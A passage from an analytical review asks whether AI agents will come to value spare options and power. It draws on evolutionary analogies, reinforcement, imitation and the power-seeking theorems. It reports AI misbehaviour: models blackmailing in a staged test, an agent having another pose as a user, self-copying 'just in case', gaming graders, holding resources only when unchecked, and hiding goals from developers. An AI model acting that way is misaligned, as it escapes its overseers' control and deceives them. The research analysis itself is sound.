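In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope emphasizes the third difference. The "sharp left turn" is a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become capable in many areas at once, and that the methods used to make them behave as intended will fail at the same time. People who expect this often cite human history. Our ancestors changed slowly for millions of years, and then within a few thousand years their descendants built cities and computers and began using contraception, which doesn't help spread their genes.

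Pope attributes the leap to human culture, which preserved some of the learning that evolution loses with each generation. Nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies. If a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates per generation, against a single update to the genes. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes to the next generation, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes (1.2 billion divided by 10,000 is 120,000). AI development has no comparable store of lost learning to recover, because developers put most of their computing into one long training run and keep the result.

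This history is more complicated than Pope's calculation suggests. Many animals learn by watching their parents, and beavers inherit dams. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and other animals already did some of it, a lack of ways to pass it on can't fully explain why only humans advanced so quickly. Perhaps language or some early piece of culture mattered more. Nobody knows the cause well enough to be sure that AI development has no counterpart to it.

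Inborn preferences are also more useful to animals than to a network that keeps everything it has learned, because each young animal has to start learning from scratch. Pope also notes that each person today learns afresh in modern surroundings, rather than having a mind that evolution trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. A laboratory pigeon likewise learns in the surroundings where it is tested, so its preference for two keys is poor evidence of what a network does when developers stop training it and put it somewhere new.

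### Whether evolution is evidence at all

Pope concludes that once we know what caused the human leap, and that AI development lacks this cause, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress. He imagines a car company whose cars explode because its owners use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from these explosions, since they already know not to use landmines.

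The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed this in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argued that everyone would find it reassuring about AI if human civilisation had taken millions of years to develop and people had consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes. He concluded that what actually happened must be at least somewhat worrying. Pope replied in a comment that the human leap was almost certain whether or not any general law of intelligence was behind it, so seeing it should not change anyone's mind.

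Mowshowitz is right about the logic, but Pope could still be right about the amount of evidence. Suppose the chance of a human leap is 99.9 per cent if a general law produces such leaps, and 98 per cent if there is no such law. Observing the leap then gives a likelihood ratio of 99.9/98, or about 1.02, which is almost no evidence for the law. Observing no leap would have given a ratio of 0.1/2, or 0.05, which is strong evidence against it. The real disagreement is over how likely the leap was without a general law, which depends on the disputed history.

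Pope also rejects comparing evolution to the programmers, which people often try once they accept his criticism of comparing it to gradient descent. Programmers choose a training method because of budgets, published results and what their colleagues will accept, none of which affected how the brain evolved. He is much more willing to draw lessons from how individual brains learn, because brains and networks share some mechanisms. For instance, a person needs far less text than GPT-4 did to learn a language, so more efficient ways of learning must exist. His objection therefore applies much more strongly to arguments from an evolved liking for control than to arguments from a learned one.

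*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes a compromise that Byrnes proposed in a January 2025 review of the debate. He replaces evolution with an intelligent designer, Ev, who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. Ev might sensibly give people a taste for sweetness and an urge to explore, then return to find them drinking cola and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. The story shows that even a designer with foresight can be surprised, but much of the surprise comes from Ev's long absence. Developers who check an agent every week are in a better position than Ev, but if they leave it to work and learn alone for months, their position may be worse than they think.

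### What selection selects for

Many arguments from evolution to AI begin with the claim that natural selection "optimised" humans for genetic fitness and failed, since people use contraception. If so, training an AI for one goal may well produce an AI that pursues a different one.

Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not itself a trait. On soot-blackened trees in industrial England, birds found dark peppered moths harder to see than light ones. If the two kinds began in equal numbers, and each dark moth left four surviving offspring and each light moth three, dark moths would make up about 88 per cent of the population after seven generations, because (4/3)<sup>7</sup> is about 7.5. Throughout, selection favoured only the colour that suited the trees, which became the light one again when the air grew cleaner.

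On this view, humans are a less alarming example. Selection favoured ancestors who wanted sex, loved their children and sought allies, and most people still want these things. People limited family size long before modern contraception. An AI might likewise keep wanting roughly what its training rewarded. This would be easier for an AI than for an animal, because developers can keep rewarding the same thing, while the traits that selection favours keep changing.

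This is reassuring about AI only if the training rewarded the right things. If selection directly favoured a drive for control, animals have kept that drive for the same reason that people still love their children, and an agent whose tasks regularly rewarded having spare options might keep a preference for them just as persistently. The training target also isn't always steady. When agents play against each other, the winning tactics change as the opponents improve, as they do between predators and prey.

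The essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and calls humans a triumph by evolution's own standard. If a typical species of great ape scores 1 for spreading its genes, humans score more than 10,000. A commenter objected that selection rewards a gene for becoming more common than its rivals, not for the total number of copies. If a gene helps its carriers have slightly more offspring but every copy makes the whole species slightly less fertile, it will spread even if it eventually drives the species extinct. A gene that helped everybody at a small disadvantage to its carriers would disappear.

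The objection assumes that the species already fills its habitat, so one family can grow only if another shrinks. Under those conditions, selection rewards getting ahead of others, and harming them works as well as improving oneself. Training a single network usually doesn't involve this kind of competition. For example, a delivery agent's score does not fall when another agent delivers more parcels. An evolved desire for power over others is therefore weaker evidence about AI than an evolved desire for having options, which can be useful even to an agent without rivals.

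### Dominance and competition between AI systems

Zador and LeCun rely on a similar point when they argue in Scientific American that because AI never had to evolve, it will not want to dominate. They cite Asian elephants, whose females are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Orangutans are also clever, but they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

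The elephants do show that intelligence doesn't have to come with a wish to dominate, because males and females are about equally clever. They also show that the wish appears where dominance is an advantage, since males that win fights have more offspring. An AI agent has no testosterone, but a developer could reward it for beating other agents, and the argument gives no reason to think this wouldn't affect what it wants. At most, Zador and LeCun have shown that AI lacks one familiar cause of dominance.

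Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the evolutionary cause is present in AI systems too. Natural selection does not require DNA. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it requires only individuals that vary, traits that pass to the next generation, and differences in how well the variants survive and spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions because companies will use many different systems, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest.

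In Hendrycks's account, selection acts on whole AI systems in the market, not on parameters during training. He imagines that one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, and although it may seldom use them, it does better when an undetected crime would be profitable. Other companies see the results and copy it. As people get used to relying on such agents, they check them less and give them bank accounts and staff to manage. Agents that gain influence and avoid being switched off then spread further, even if nobody wanted those traits. Careful developers cannot prevent this by themselves, because less careful ones will outcompete them.

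Hendrycks's argument about incentives is serious, but it holds only if the market rewards the dangerous traits more than it punishes them. A company whose agent commits crimes can lose its customers or end up in court. The extra profit must also come from the agent's own motives. If the agent breaks the law because its owner told it not to get caught, the result is harmful but is little evidence of whether AI will come to want power for itself.

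### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders produced obedient and gentle dogs through variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in a broad sense that includes breeding, then draws a conclusion about selfishness that holds only for blind selection in the wild.

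Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most typical cases, offspring inherit small random changes from one or two parents. AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors, so the family tree of AI systems is badly tangled. Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is who does the selecting, and they count a population as domesticated when people control its reproduction. People decided what to build after GPT-4, which did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself with small variations.

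They cite aviation and nuclear power to answer the worry that competition will make developers reckless. Both industries were competitive or politically charged, and both became safer as customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They admit that AI has a much wider range of uses, which makes it harder to list everything that could go wrong. They also admit that developers don't understand how their networks work internally, but point out that breeders knew nothing about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato plants turned poisonous, but it didn't produce animals bent on domination.

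Domestication does not guarantee safety, however. Some people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI systems to kill. Safety depends on what the breeder or developer wants and whether the resulting animal or AI system turns out as intended.

The best-known attempt to breed for tameness alone suggests that breeders can get what they want quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, choosing as parents the animals that reacted most calmly to people. Within several generations, some cubs wagged their tails at people and sought them out. Some foxes also had floppy ears or patchy coats, although nobody had selected for these. Critics have since traced the animals to Canadian farms that had bred foxes for decades, where white patches existed before the experiment, and they doubt that selection for tameness brings a whole set of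 other changes. But the increase in tameness, which is the result that supports Boudry and Friederich, is not in serious doubt.

Selective breeding can produce harmful behaviour even when people control reproduction completely and have a harmless aim. In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir points out that when breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got more aggressive hens, which laid more than their neighbours partly by bullying them. Researchers who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate larvae, though one might have expected insects that bred less. Simplicia answers that the breeders hadn't thought carefully about what they were selecting for, which is true, but easier to see afterwards. Breeders who compared the output of whole coops would not have given bullies this advantage.

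The hens are evidence that having a human do the selecting is not enough to prevent dominance. As with wild animals, each hen's success depended on doing better than its neighbours. Developers who rank agents against each other in a shared environment could also end up selecting for dominance, though this is less likely if they score each agent alone.

Domestication also seems to leave smaller preferences intact. The hens that Goldsmith tested were domesticated, yet they showed some preference for two keys. Laboratory pigeons and rats also come from domesticated stock. Nobody bred these animals to be indifferent to choice, because a hen that likes having two keys causes a farmer no trouble. Similarly, developers who remove every sign of aggression from an agent may leave a mild preference for having options, because they have no reason to notice it.

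Unlike a dog, an AI agent could work out which traits its developers are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would pretend only if it were already selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. For a Darwinian explanation to work, the selfishness would have to grow over many generations without the developers ever noticing and selecting against it. This reply answers the claim that selection by itself creates deceitful agents, but it does not cover an agent that picked up an unwanted goal in some other way. An agent has a reason to hide any goal that developers would remove, whether or not the goal is selfish.

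### If AI systems begin to reproduce on their own

Hendrycks and his critics Boudry and Friederich agree that blind selection could favour AI systems that resist being switched off if those systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich say such systems would have "gone feral", as escaped farm animals do. But they doubt that very intelligent systems would leave their own development to chance. Such systems might plan their successors deliberately and give them whatever traits they preferred.

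The debate became more urgent in April 2026, when the journal PNAS published *Evolvable AI*, a paper by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry). They warn that existing trends may soon produce AI systems whose parts and learning rules can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without anyone directing it. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

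They expect evolution in AI to be faster than in animals. An animal's genes do not pass on what it learned, but according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria, which pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. A language model might similarly predict what it needs to survive and copy itself, then find the code and add it. Boudry and Friederich had treated such borrowing as a reason to consider AI less Darwinian. Both descriptions can be correct, because borrowing makes the process less like ordinary animal evolution and could also make a population of runaway programs adapt much faster.

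Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Boudry agrees that control of reproduction is what matters, but argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the world is further from the ecosystem scenario than they suggest. He followed this in July with a reply in PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. The disagreement is now mostly about how soon AI systems could escape human control and how well they could survive afterwards, and the example of pigeons doesn't help settle either question.

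Keeping AI systems domesticated would remove the conditions in which animals evolved a drive for dominance, but an agent could still learn from its rewards to prefer having options.

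## Tracing how training could make an agent value options

Three processes could lead an agent to prefer having options. Keeping options open may have helped it succeed during training, so reward strengthened the preference (reinforcement). It may have learned the preference from text written by and about people who want control (imitation). Or its developers may have added a reward for having options (design).

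Reinforcement, imitation and design can all shape the same agent, but animals and people play a different role in the argument for each. Reinforcement resembles the way a pigeon might learn from food to like having two keys. When an AI system learns by imitating people, human drives are one of the causes of what it does. We learn only what somebody decided to build when the preference for options comes from design.

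### Reinforcement and Turner's argument

Reinforcement learning acts on computations inside the network that make some actions more likely than others. The online essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls these computations cognitive patterns. One pattern might make a robot reach for trash whenever it sees some. If reaching for trash brings reward, training gives that pattern more influence over the robot's actions.

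Suppose an agent finishes a task because it reserved a second server, and the action is rewarded. The agent might have a pattern of reserving servers only when a task needs them, or of reserving them wherever it can. Training would strengthen either pattern, because the reward depends on the action and not on why the pattern led to it.

Turner's 2024 argument that AI may want power for its own sake depends on this ambiguity. It has six premises:

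1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. Setting them up will strengthen behaviour that completes tasks reliably, and the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reward it again and again for having sought power.
6. The computations that this strengthens are likely to pursue power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

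Turner concludes that the AI will probably seek power for its own sake when it can, though another version of the argument claims only "a decent chance" of this. The first five premises are fairly easy to accept if power includes ordinary things like money and computing time. The sixth is much less certain, because the same rewards would also strengthen a habit of gaining power for a task and giving it up afterwards. Turner recognises that developers may strengthen either motive whether they reward an agent's results or its methods, so he favours feedback based on activity inside the network.

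In Turner's mild example, an agent reserves slightly more computing time than it needs, and each decision looks like an innocent mistake. In his serious example, the agent copies itself to another computer "just in case" and reasons that this is in the user's interest. The agent might care about people and still keep taking a little more.

He compares this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, and flattery wins approval in many conversations. This strengthens computations that echo the user's beliefs as well as answer the question. Sycophancy shows how training for a broad kind of success can produce a trait that nobody asked for. But approval is what the raters score, whereas power usually earns no reward until the agent uses it to finish a task, so reward should encourage flattery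 more directly than it encourages a liking for power.

*The behavioral selection model* also argues that gathering resources in coding tasks can help bring about reward, but that an agent that did nothing else would score badly. The agent needs other motives that lead it to turn the resources into finished code. A liking for resources is therefore more plausible as one drive among many than as an agent's dominant aim.

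Reward can strengthen only behavior that the agent tries. The same essay notes that many current models probably finish training without learning certain ways of cheating because they never tried them. An agent will easily stumble on keeping a spare file or reserving extra time, but less easily on taking over somebody's account.

Turner made two predictions about systems built within three years. The first was that developers would find it easier to steer agents towards seeking power than towards other goals. The second was that agents in situations unlike their training would seek power in ways that don't seem to be part of any larger plan.

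### How costs could limit the habit

Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks without a spare resource, such as a second server, and at 90% with one. Each success earns 1 point and holding the spare costs *c* points. If the agent holds the spare with probability *p*, its expected reward is

*p*(0.9 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(0.6) = 0.6 + *p*(0.3 − *c*).

Training favours holding the spare more often when *c* is below 0.3, because this raises the expected reward, and discourages it when *c* is above 0.3.

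Training also changes the habit faster the further *c* is from 0.3. Suppose a single parameter θ controls the habit, with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−θ</sup>), and the agent starts by holding the spare half the time. With a step size of 1 and *c* = 0.1, gradient descent takes roughly 120 steps to raise *p* to 95%. With *c* = 0.29, it takes about 2,500. If training stopped after 500 steps, the agent with *c* = 0.29 would hold the spare only about three-quarters of the time.

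Further spares usually add less. The first one prevents three-quarters of the failures, cutting the failure rate from 40% to 10%. If each additional spare prevents three-quarters of the remaining failures, the second cuts the rate from 10% to 2.5%.

| Spares held | Success rate | Added by the last spare | Worth it at 0.1 each? | Worth it at 0.01 each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – | – | – |
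| 1 | 90% | 0.300 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 97.5% | 0.075 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 99.4% | 0.019 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.005 | No | No |

Training would therefore favour holding one spare at the higher penalty and three at the lower. If there were no penalty, training would never discourage adding another spare, though the extra reward from each additional one would soon become tiny.

If the developers check 5% of tasks and deduct 2 points for holding a second spare, the penalty takes away an extra 0.1 points per task on average, more than the 0.075 the spare adds. But an agent that can tell when they are checking might learn to hold the second spare only when they aren't. If the developers instead set a hard limit of two spares in every training task, the agent gets no training in what to do when it could have a thousand.

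The example also shows when training would favour a general liking for spares over judging each case. Suppose holding the spare lowers the score by 0.1 points in every task, but having it adds 0.3 points in only half of them. Compared with never holding it, always holding it gains 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.05 points per task, while holding it only where it helps gains 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1 points. Training would therefore favour the general liking only if the time spent judging lowered the score by more than 0.05 points per task.

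Animals may rely on a built-in preference for spare options because it is hard to judge each time whether they will need one. An agent that can judge this easily is under less pressure to develop such a general preference. More capable agents may therefore be less likely to acquire the preference this way, although they could also find more uses for whatever they hold.

A bounded habit need not do much harm. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares unintended preferences of this kind to hunger, which people today can satisfy fairly cheaply. If an agent likes to have two spare servers, its developers can let it have them. Redwood Research thinks the danger arises when the agent's best way to get what it wants is to evade its developers' control.

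### Gwern's objection and how to test it

Gwern saw no difference between the drive Turner described and ordinary instrumental behaviour. On this view, both of Turner's predictions had already come true for unremarkable reasons. Language models are easy to steer in many directions, and a flexible agent uses rules of thumb that belong to no larger plan. A muscle has no purpose of its own when it contracts in response to a signal, but the movement is still a means to something else. Similarly, even if part of a network "wants" power, the agent as a whole may be using power as a means.

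Another commenter relayed Turner's reply that he meant the agent as a whole. Training shapes the agent's parts so that the whole agent seeks power even when none of its plans calls for it, but the parts are not themselves agents with desires.

Gwern seems right that the two predictions cannot settle the matter. For example, an agent being easy to steer towards power means little unless it is harder to steer towards goals that were just as familiar from training but less useful. Another commenter suggested that a better sign would be an agent seeking power even in a task where the best strategy needs none, which may happen if seeking power has nearly always worked.

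But seeking more power than before doesn't show that an agent values power for its own sake. Suppose the agent in the example held one spare during training, when spares cost 0.1, and the cost later falls to 0.01. An agent with a fixed habit will still hold one. An agent that treats spares purely as a means will hold three, because three are worth having at the new cost. An agent that likes spares for their own sake may hold ten. All three behaved identically in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the earlier essay, says the reason to ask about motives is that agents that act alike in training may act very differently once people are using them.

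A more telling test is still whether the agent will give something up to keep a spare option it knows is useless. As with animals, it is hard to make sure that the agent knows this. Telling it may not be enough, since it might doubt what it reads or think the message is a test.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a method that could be adapted. It tests whether a model tries to please the grader, meaning whoever or whatever scores its work, instead of pursuing the intended goal. Apollo Research, which published the study, points out that the two motives produce identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. The researchers therefore train two copies of a model on invented documents, giving each copy the opposite impression of what the grader prefers. If the copies then behave differently, the model's behaviour depends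 on what it believes the grader wants. Models became much more sensitive to these beliefs when the researchers deliberately trained them to exploit flaws in their grading.

To test whether an agent values options for their own sake, experimenters could train one copy of it on documents saying that spare servers often rescue a task, and another on documents saying that they never do. If only the first copy pays for a spare server, it values the spare as a means to completing the task. If both pay the same amount, their beliefs about the spare's usefulness don't explain the choice.

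Even then, the agent might just be repeating a routine. To check, the experimenters could block the usual way of reserving a server and leave a less familiar way open. An agent that wants the spare should look for another way to get it, whereas an agent following a routine should try the old command and move on. An agent that goes out of its way to pay for a spare it believes is useless isn't behaving like an ordinary instrumental reasoner.

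### Christiano's warning about high scores

Reward can also strengthen a wish for reward itself, or for whatever brings high marks. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano meant AI systems pursuing their own goals while people are powerless to stop them. Christiano put the risk at about 50% if AI development continues as fast as possible.

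*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the concern that this kind of training rewards high scores rather than a real wish to help, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that had a second agent pose as a user to win over a person who was in its way. The agent was trying to gain influence, but for the sake of its task.

The warning doesn't rest on animal drives. Reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) and a liking for spare resources also need different remedies. According to a summary of a later interview in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), better graders and fixes for reward hacks should help for the next few generations of models. Those measures might do little about a mild liking for spare servers, because a grader that scores only finished work wouldn't mark it down.

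### Imitation as a direct link to human drives

Much of the human writing that language models first learn to predict is about people who want control. Employees plot for promotion, teenagers want to choose their own clothes and generals want more territory. To predict what such people will do next, a model needs some representation of what they want.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. In one example, a model trained only to predict text completes a story about David, who has long wanted a senior job when a former colleague asks him to recommend her for it. He gives her a lukewarm reference. The model had to represent David's ambition to complete the story. The assistant draws on the same characters, so Marks and colleagues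 expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment.

Imitation makes human drives a cause of AI behaviour and not merely an analogy for it. In the argument from pigeons, evolution and machine training are separate processes that might have similar results, so the argument depends on how alike they are. With imitation, people's wish for control affects what they write, and training on that writing changes the model. This is true whether people are born with the wish or learn it. But human writing also describes people who are content with a modest amount of control and people who despise tyrants, so a model could learn limits on the drive along with the drive itself.

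Several findings support the general mechanism. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", though nobody had an obvious reason to train it to talk as if it were human. Marks and colleagues also discuss models that began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world after training on insecure computer code. In one such case, researchers traced the change largely to an internal feature that was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

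Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving badly or well. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

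Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the Claude 4 models that resorted to blackmail in a staged test. It decided that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which left the models to fall back on what they had learned from text. The company also considered whether its later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, directly or through other tasks. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying that the later training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

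Both findings, however, concern what people write about AI, not what they want for themselves. Human drives may still be the original source, if novelists gave their machines a human fear of death and wish to rule. But whether ordinary human wishes for control lead an AI agent to value options remains untested. Researchers could test this by training matched models on text with no AI characters and with more or fewer stories about people seeking control, then offering each model a choice between free and forced branches.

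One experiment suggests that the preference doesn't transfer automatically. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared language models with 29,493 people playing *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. Some discoveries open up far more possibilities than others. For example, "human" leads to 83 further elements and "alien" to only one. The researchers measured how strongly each player's choices favoured elements with many possibilities, which they call empowerment.

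| Player | Elements discovered in 500 turns, on average | Weight on empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | Clearly positive |
| GPT-4o | 35 | Near zero |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | Near zero |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | Near zero |
| o1 | 177 | Higher than people's |

GPT-4o and the Llama models were trained on vast amounts of human writing, but they gave almost no weight to empowerment, which mattered to human players. The larger Llama model did represent how many possibilities an element had, but mostly in its late layers, after its early layers had largely determined the choice. OpenAI's o1, which had further training in reasoning, gave empowerment more weight than people did.

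This counts against the idea that imitation alone passes on a human taste for options, and it fits the idea that training for success encourages option-seeking. But the goal of the game was to discover elements, so o1 may have sought options only as a means to that goal. The models also date from 2024, and a newer one might behave differently even before reasoning training.

The balance between imitation and reinforcement could shift as developers use more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues think this could make their account less accurate, though they had not noticed this happening during 2025, when developers greatly increased this later stage of training.

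### Learning a reward from people's choices

People's wishes can also reach the agent through its reward. Developers often train a model to infer what people like from their choices, then use that model to reward the agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A system that learns only from her choice can mistake vegetables for something she wants in themselves when she wants them only as a means to health.

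They prove that a common method can make this mistake. Suppose people compare single steps that begin in the same situation, and judge each step by both its immediate reward and what they expect to follow. With enough data, the method learns the total future benefit of each situation and treats it as an immediate reward.

Even a small error of this kind can have large effects. In their example, an agent waits a long time for an opportunity, passes through an intermediate stage that costs 1 point, and reaches a goal worth *M* points before it has to wait again. The intermediate stage is like holding money, and the goal is like spending it. If the wait averages 100 steps and *M* is 100, each round takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward wrongly gives 5 points for each step spent holding money, completing rounds earns about 1.03 learned points per step,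 while holding the money forever earns 5. The agent therefore never spends the money, and under the true reward it loses a point at every step.

The result depends on a goal the agent can reach only rarely and a means it can keep indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues prove it only for this simple case, though they expect similar problems in more complex ones. Money, access and spare computing time all seem to be means of this kind. Reinforcement trains the agent here, but people's attitudes determine what it reinforces. If people chose control partly because they enjoy it, the learned reward could include that enjoyment too.

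### Design

Developers sometimes reward option-seeking on purpose, as in the simulations where programmers made empowerment the agent's goal. Others give agents a bonus for reaching new places to encourage exploration. Pan and colleagues suggest training language models with explicit exploration objectives. An agent built this way may collect options very persistently, but its behavior isn't evidence of what agents do by default.

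Some cases fall in between. Marklund and colleagues note that people who write rewards by hand often reward useful means, because an agent learns faster when it doesn't have to wait for the final result. For example, a programmer who wants an agent to learn to open doors might give it a point for picking up a key. If the agent then collects keys it doesn't need, the programmer didn't intend that, but the bonus still caused it. When estimating what training produces by default, it makes sense to count this as design, since a developer who left out the bonus would not have created the same pressure to collect keys.

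Experimenters can check by training the same agent with and without the bonus, then testing both versions in a setting where spare keys are useless and a burden to carry. They should also check the agent's instructions, because an operator who tells it to plan for emergencies has given it an ordinary reason to keep spares.

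## Judging whether keeping options open leads to accumulating power

An agent that always reserves a second server is at most a nuisance. To become dangerous, it would have to gather more and more power, including power that other people need. Several mathematical results show that agents with very different goals often do best by keeping their options open. These results seem to support the step from reserving a spare server to accumulating power, but it is easy to read more into them than has been proved.

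### A dead end and a junction

Suppose an agent is at a fork in a path. One branch leads to a single outcome, and the other leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any one of three other outcomes. Once it reaches an outcome, it stays there. We don't know how rewarding each outcome is for the agent, so we treat the rewards as random numbers drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie beyond the junction. An agent that heads for its best outcome will take the junction three times in four. If nine outcomes lay beyond the junction, the agent would take it 90% of the time.

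This agent has no liking for junctions. It goes through one because whatever it wants is probably on the other side.

The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent collects one at every step, including at the junction itself. Averaged over time with discount factor γ, the dead end is worth its own reward, *x*, and the other branch is worth (1 − γ)*w* + γ*m*, where *w* is the reward at the junction and *m* is the best of the three rewards beyond it. On average, *w* is 1/2 and *m* is 3/4. Because *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that it is lower than the value of the other branch equals the average of that value:

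(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 0.5 + γ/4.

An agent that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) takes the junction half the time, and an agent with γ = 0.9 takes it 72.5% of the time.

In a version where the agent is rewarded only for its final outcome, a penalty of 0.25 at the junction lowers how often it goes there from 75% to about 50%, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to about 27%. The preference for the junction also depends on the three outcomes beyond it having different rewards. If their rewards were always equal, they would count as one outcome, and the agent would go that way only half the time, even without a penalty.

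### What the theorem about optimal agents covers

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* extends this reasoning to much larger environments. Its measure of an agent's power in a situation *s* is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. With evenly spread rewards, the junction has a power of 3/4 and the dead end has a power of 1/2. Turner and colleagues prefer this measure to empowerment, which requires choosing an arbitrary number of steps to look ahead. The formula includes only the agent, so it measures something narrower than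 power over other people.

The theorem doesn't require independent random rewards. A list of four rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The dead end gets the 10 in six of them, and an outcome beyond the junction gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that if one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything the other action offers, then for any starting list of rewards, at least as many reassignments favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

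Agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future tend not to end up in any particular final state. Researchers often model shutdown as a single final state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, touching a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities open. Under most reward functions, the best strategy is to avoid the ghost, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score.

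The proofs assume an environment with a finite number of situations, an agent that sees everything relevant and always acts optimally, and options similar enough to count as copies of each other. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

Even within these assumptions, the theorem covers keeping options open but not accumulating them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also say that nobody yet understands formally when agents that seek power in their sense would take it from other agents.

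The move that gives an agent more power is not always the best one, either. In one of their examples, the agent can reach three final outcomes by going north but only two of them by going north-east. Going north gives it more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best move for only a third of reward functions, because north-east is the shorter route to the two shared outcomes.

Agents also have to use up their options to get what they want. Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* compares this to earning money in order to spend it (MDPs are Markov decision processes, the kind of environment in the theorem). The agent at the junction must eventually pick one outcome and give up the other two. An agent that valued options for their own sake might stay at the junction forever.

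### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents are seldom optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It considers any decision-making procedure with a setting that someone can change, such as its reward function. The procedure is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its setting leads it to the first set, rearranging the setting would lead it to the second.

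Suppose an agent at the fork heads for the dead end because that outcome has the highest reward. Swapping the dead end's reward with that of any of the three other outcomes would make the agent go through the junction instead. Each assignment of rewards that leads to the dead end therefore has three counterparts that lead to the junction. In general, if each assignment that favours the smaller set of outcomes has *n* separate counterparts that favour the larger set, at least *n* times as many assignments favour the larger set.

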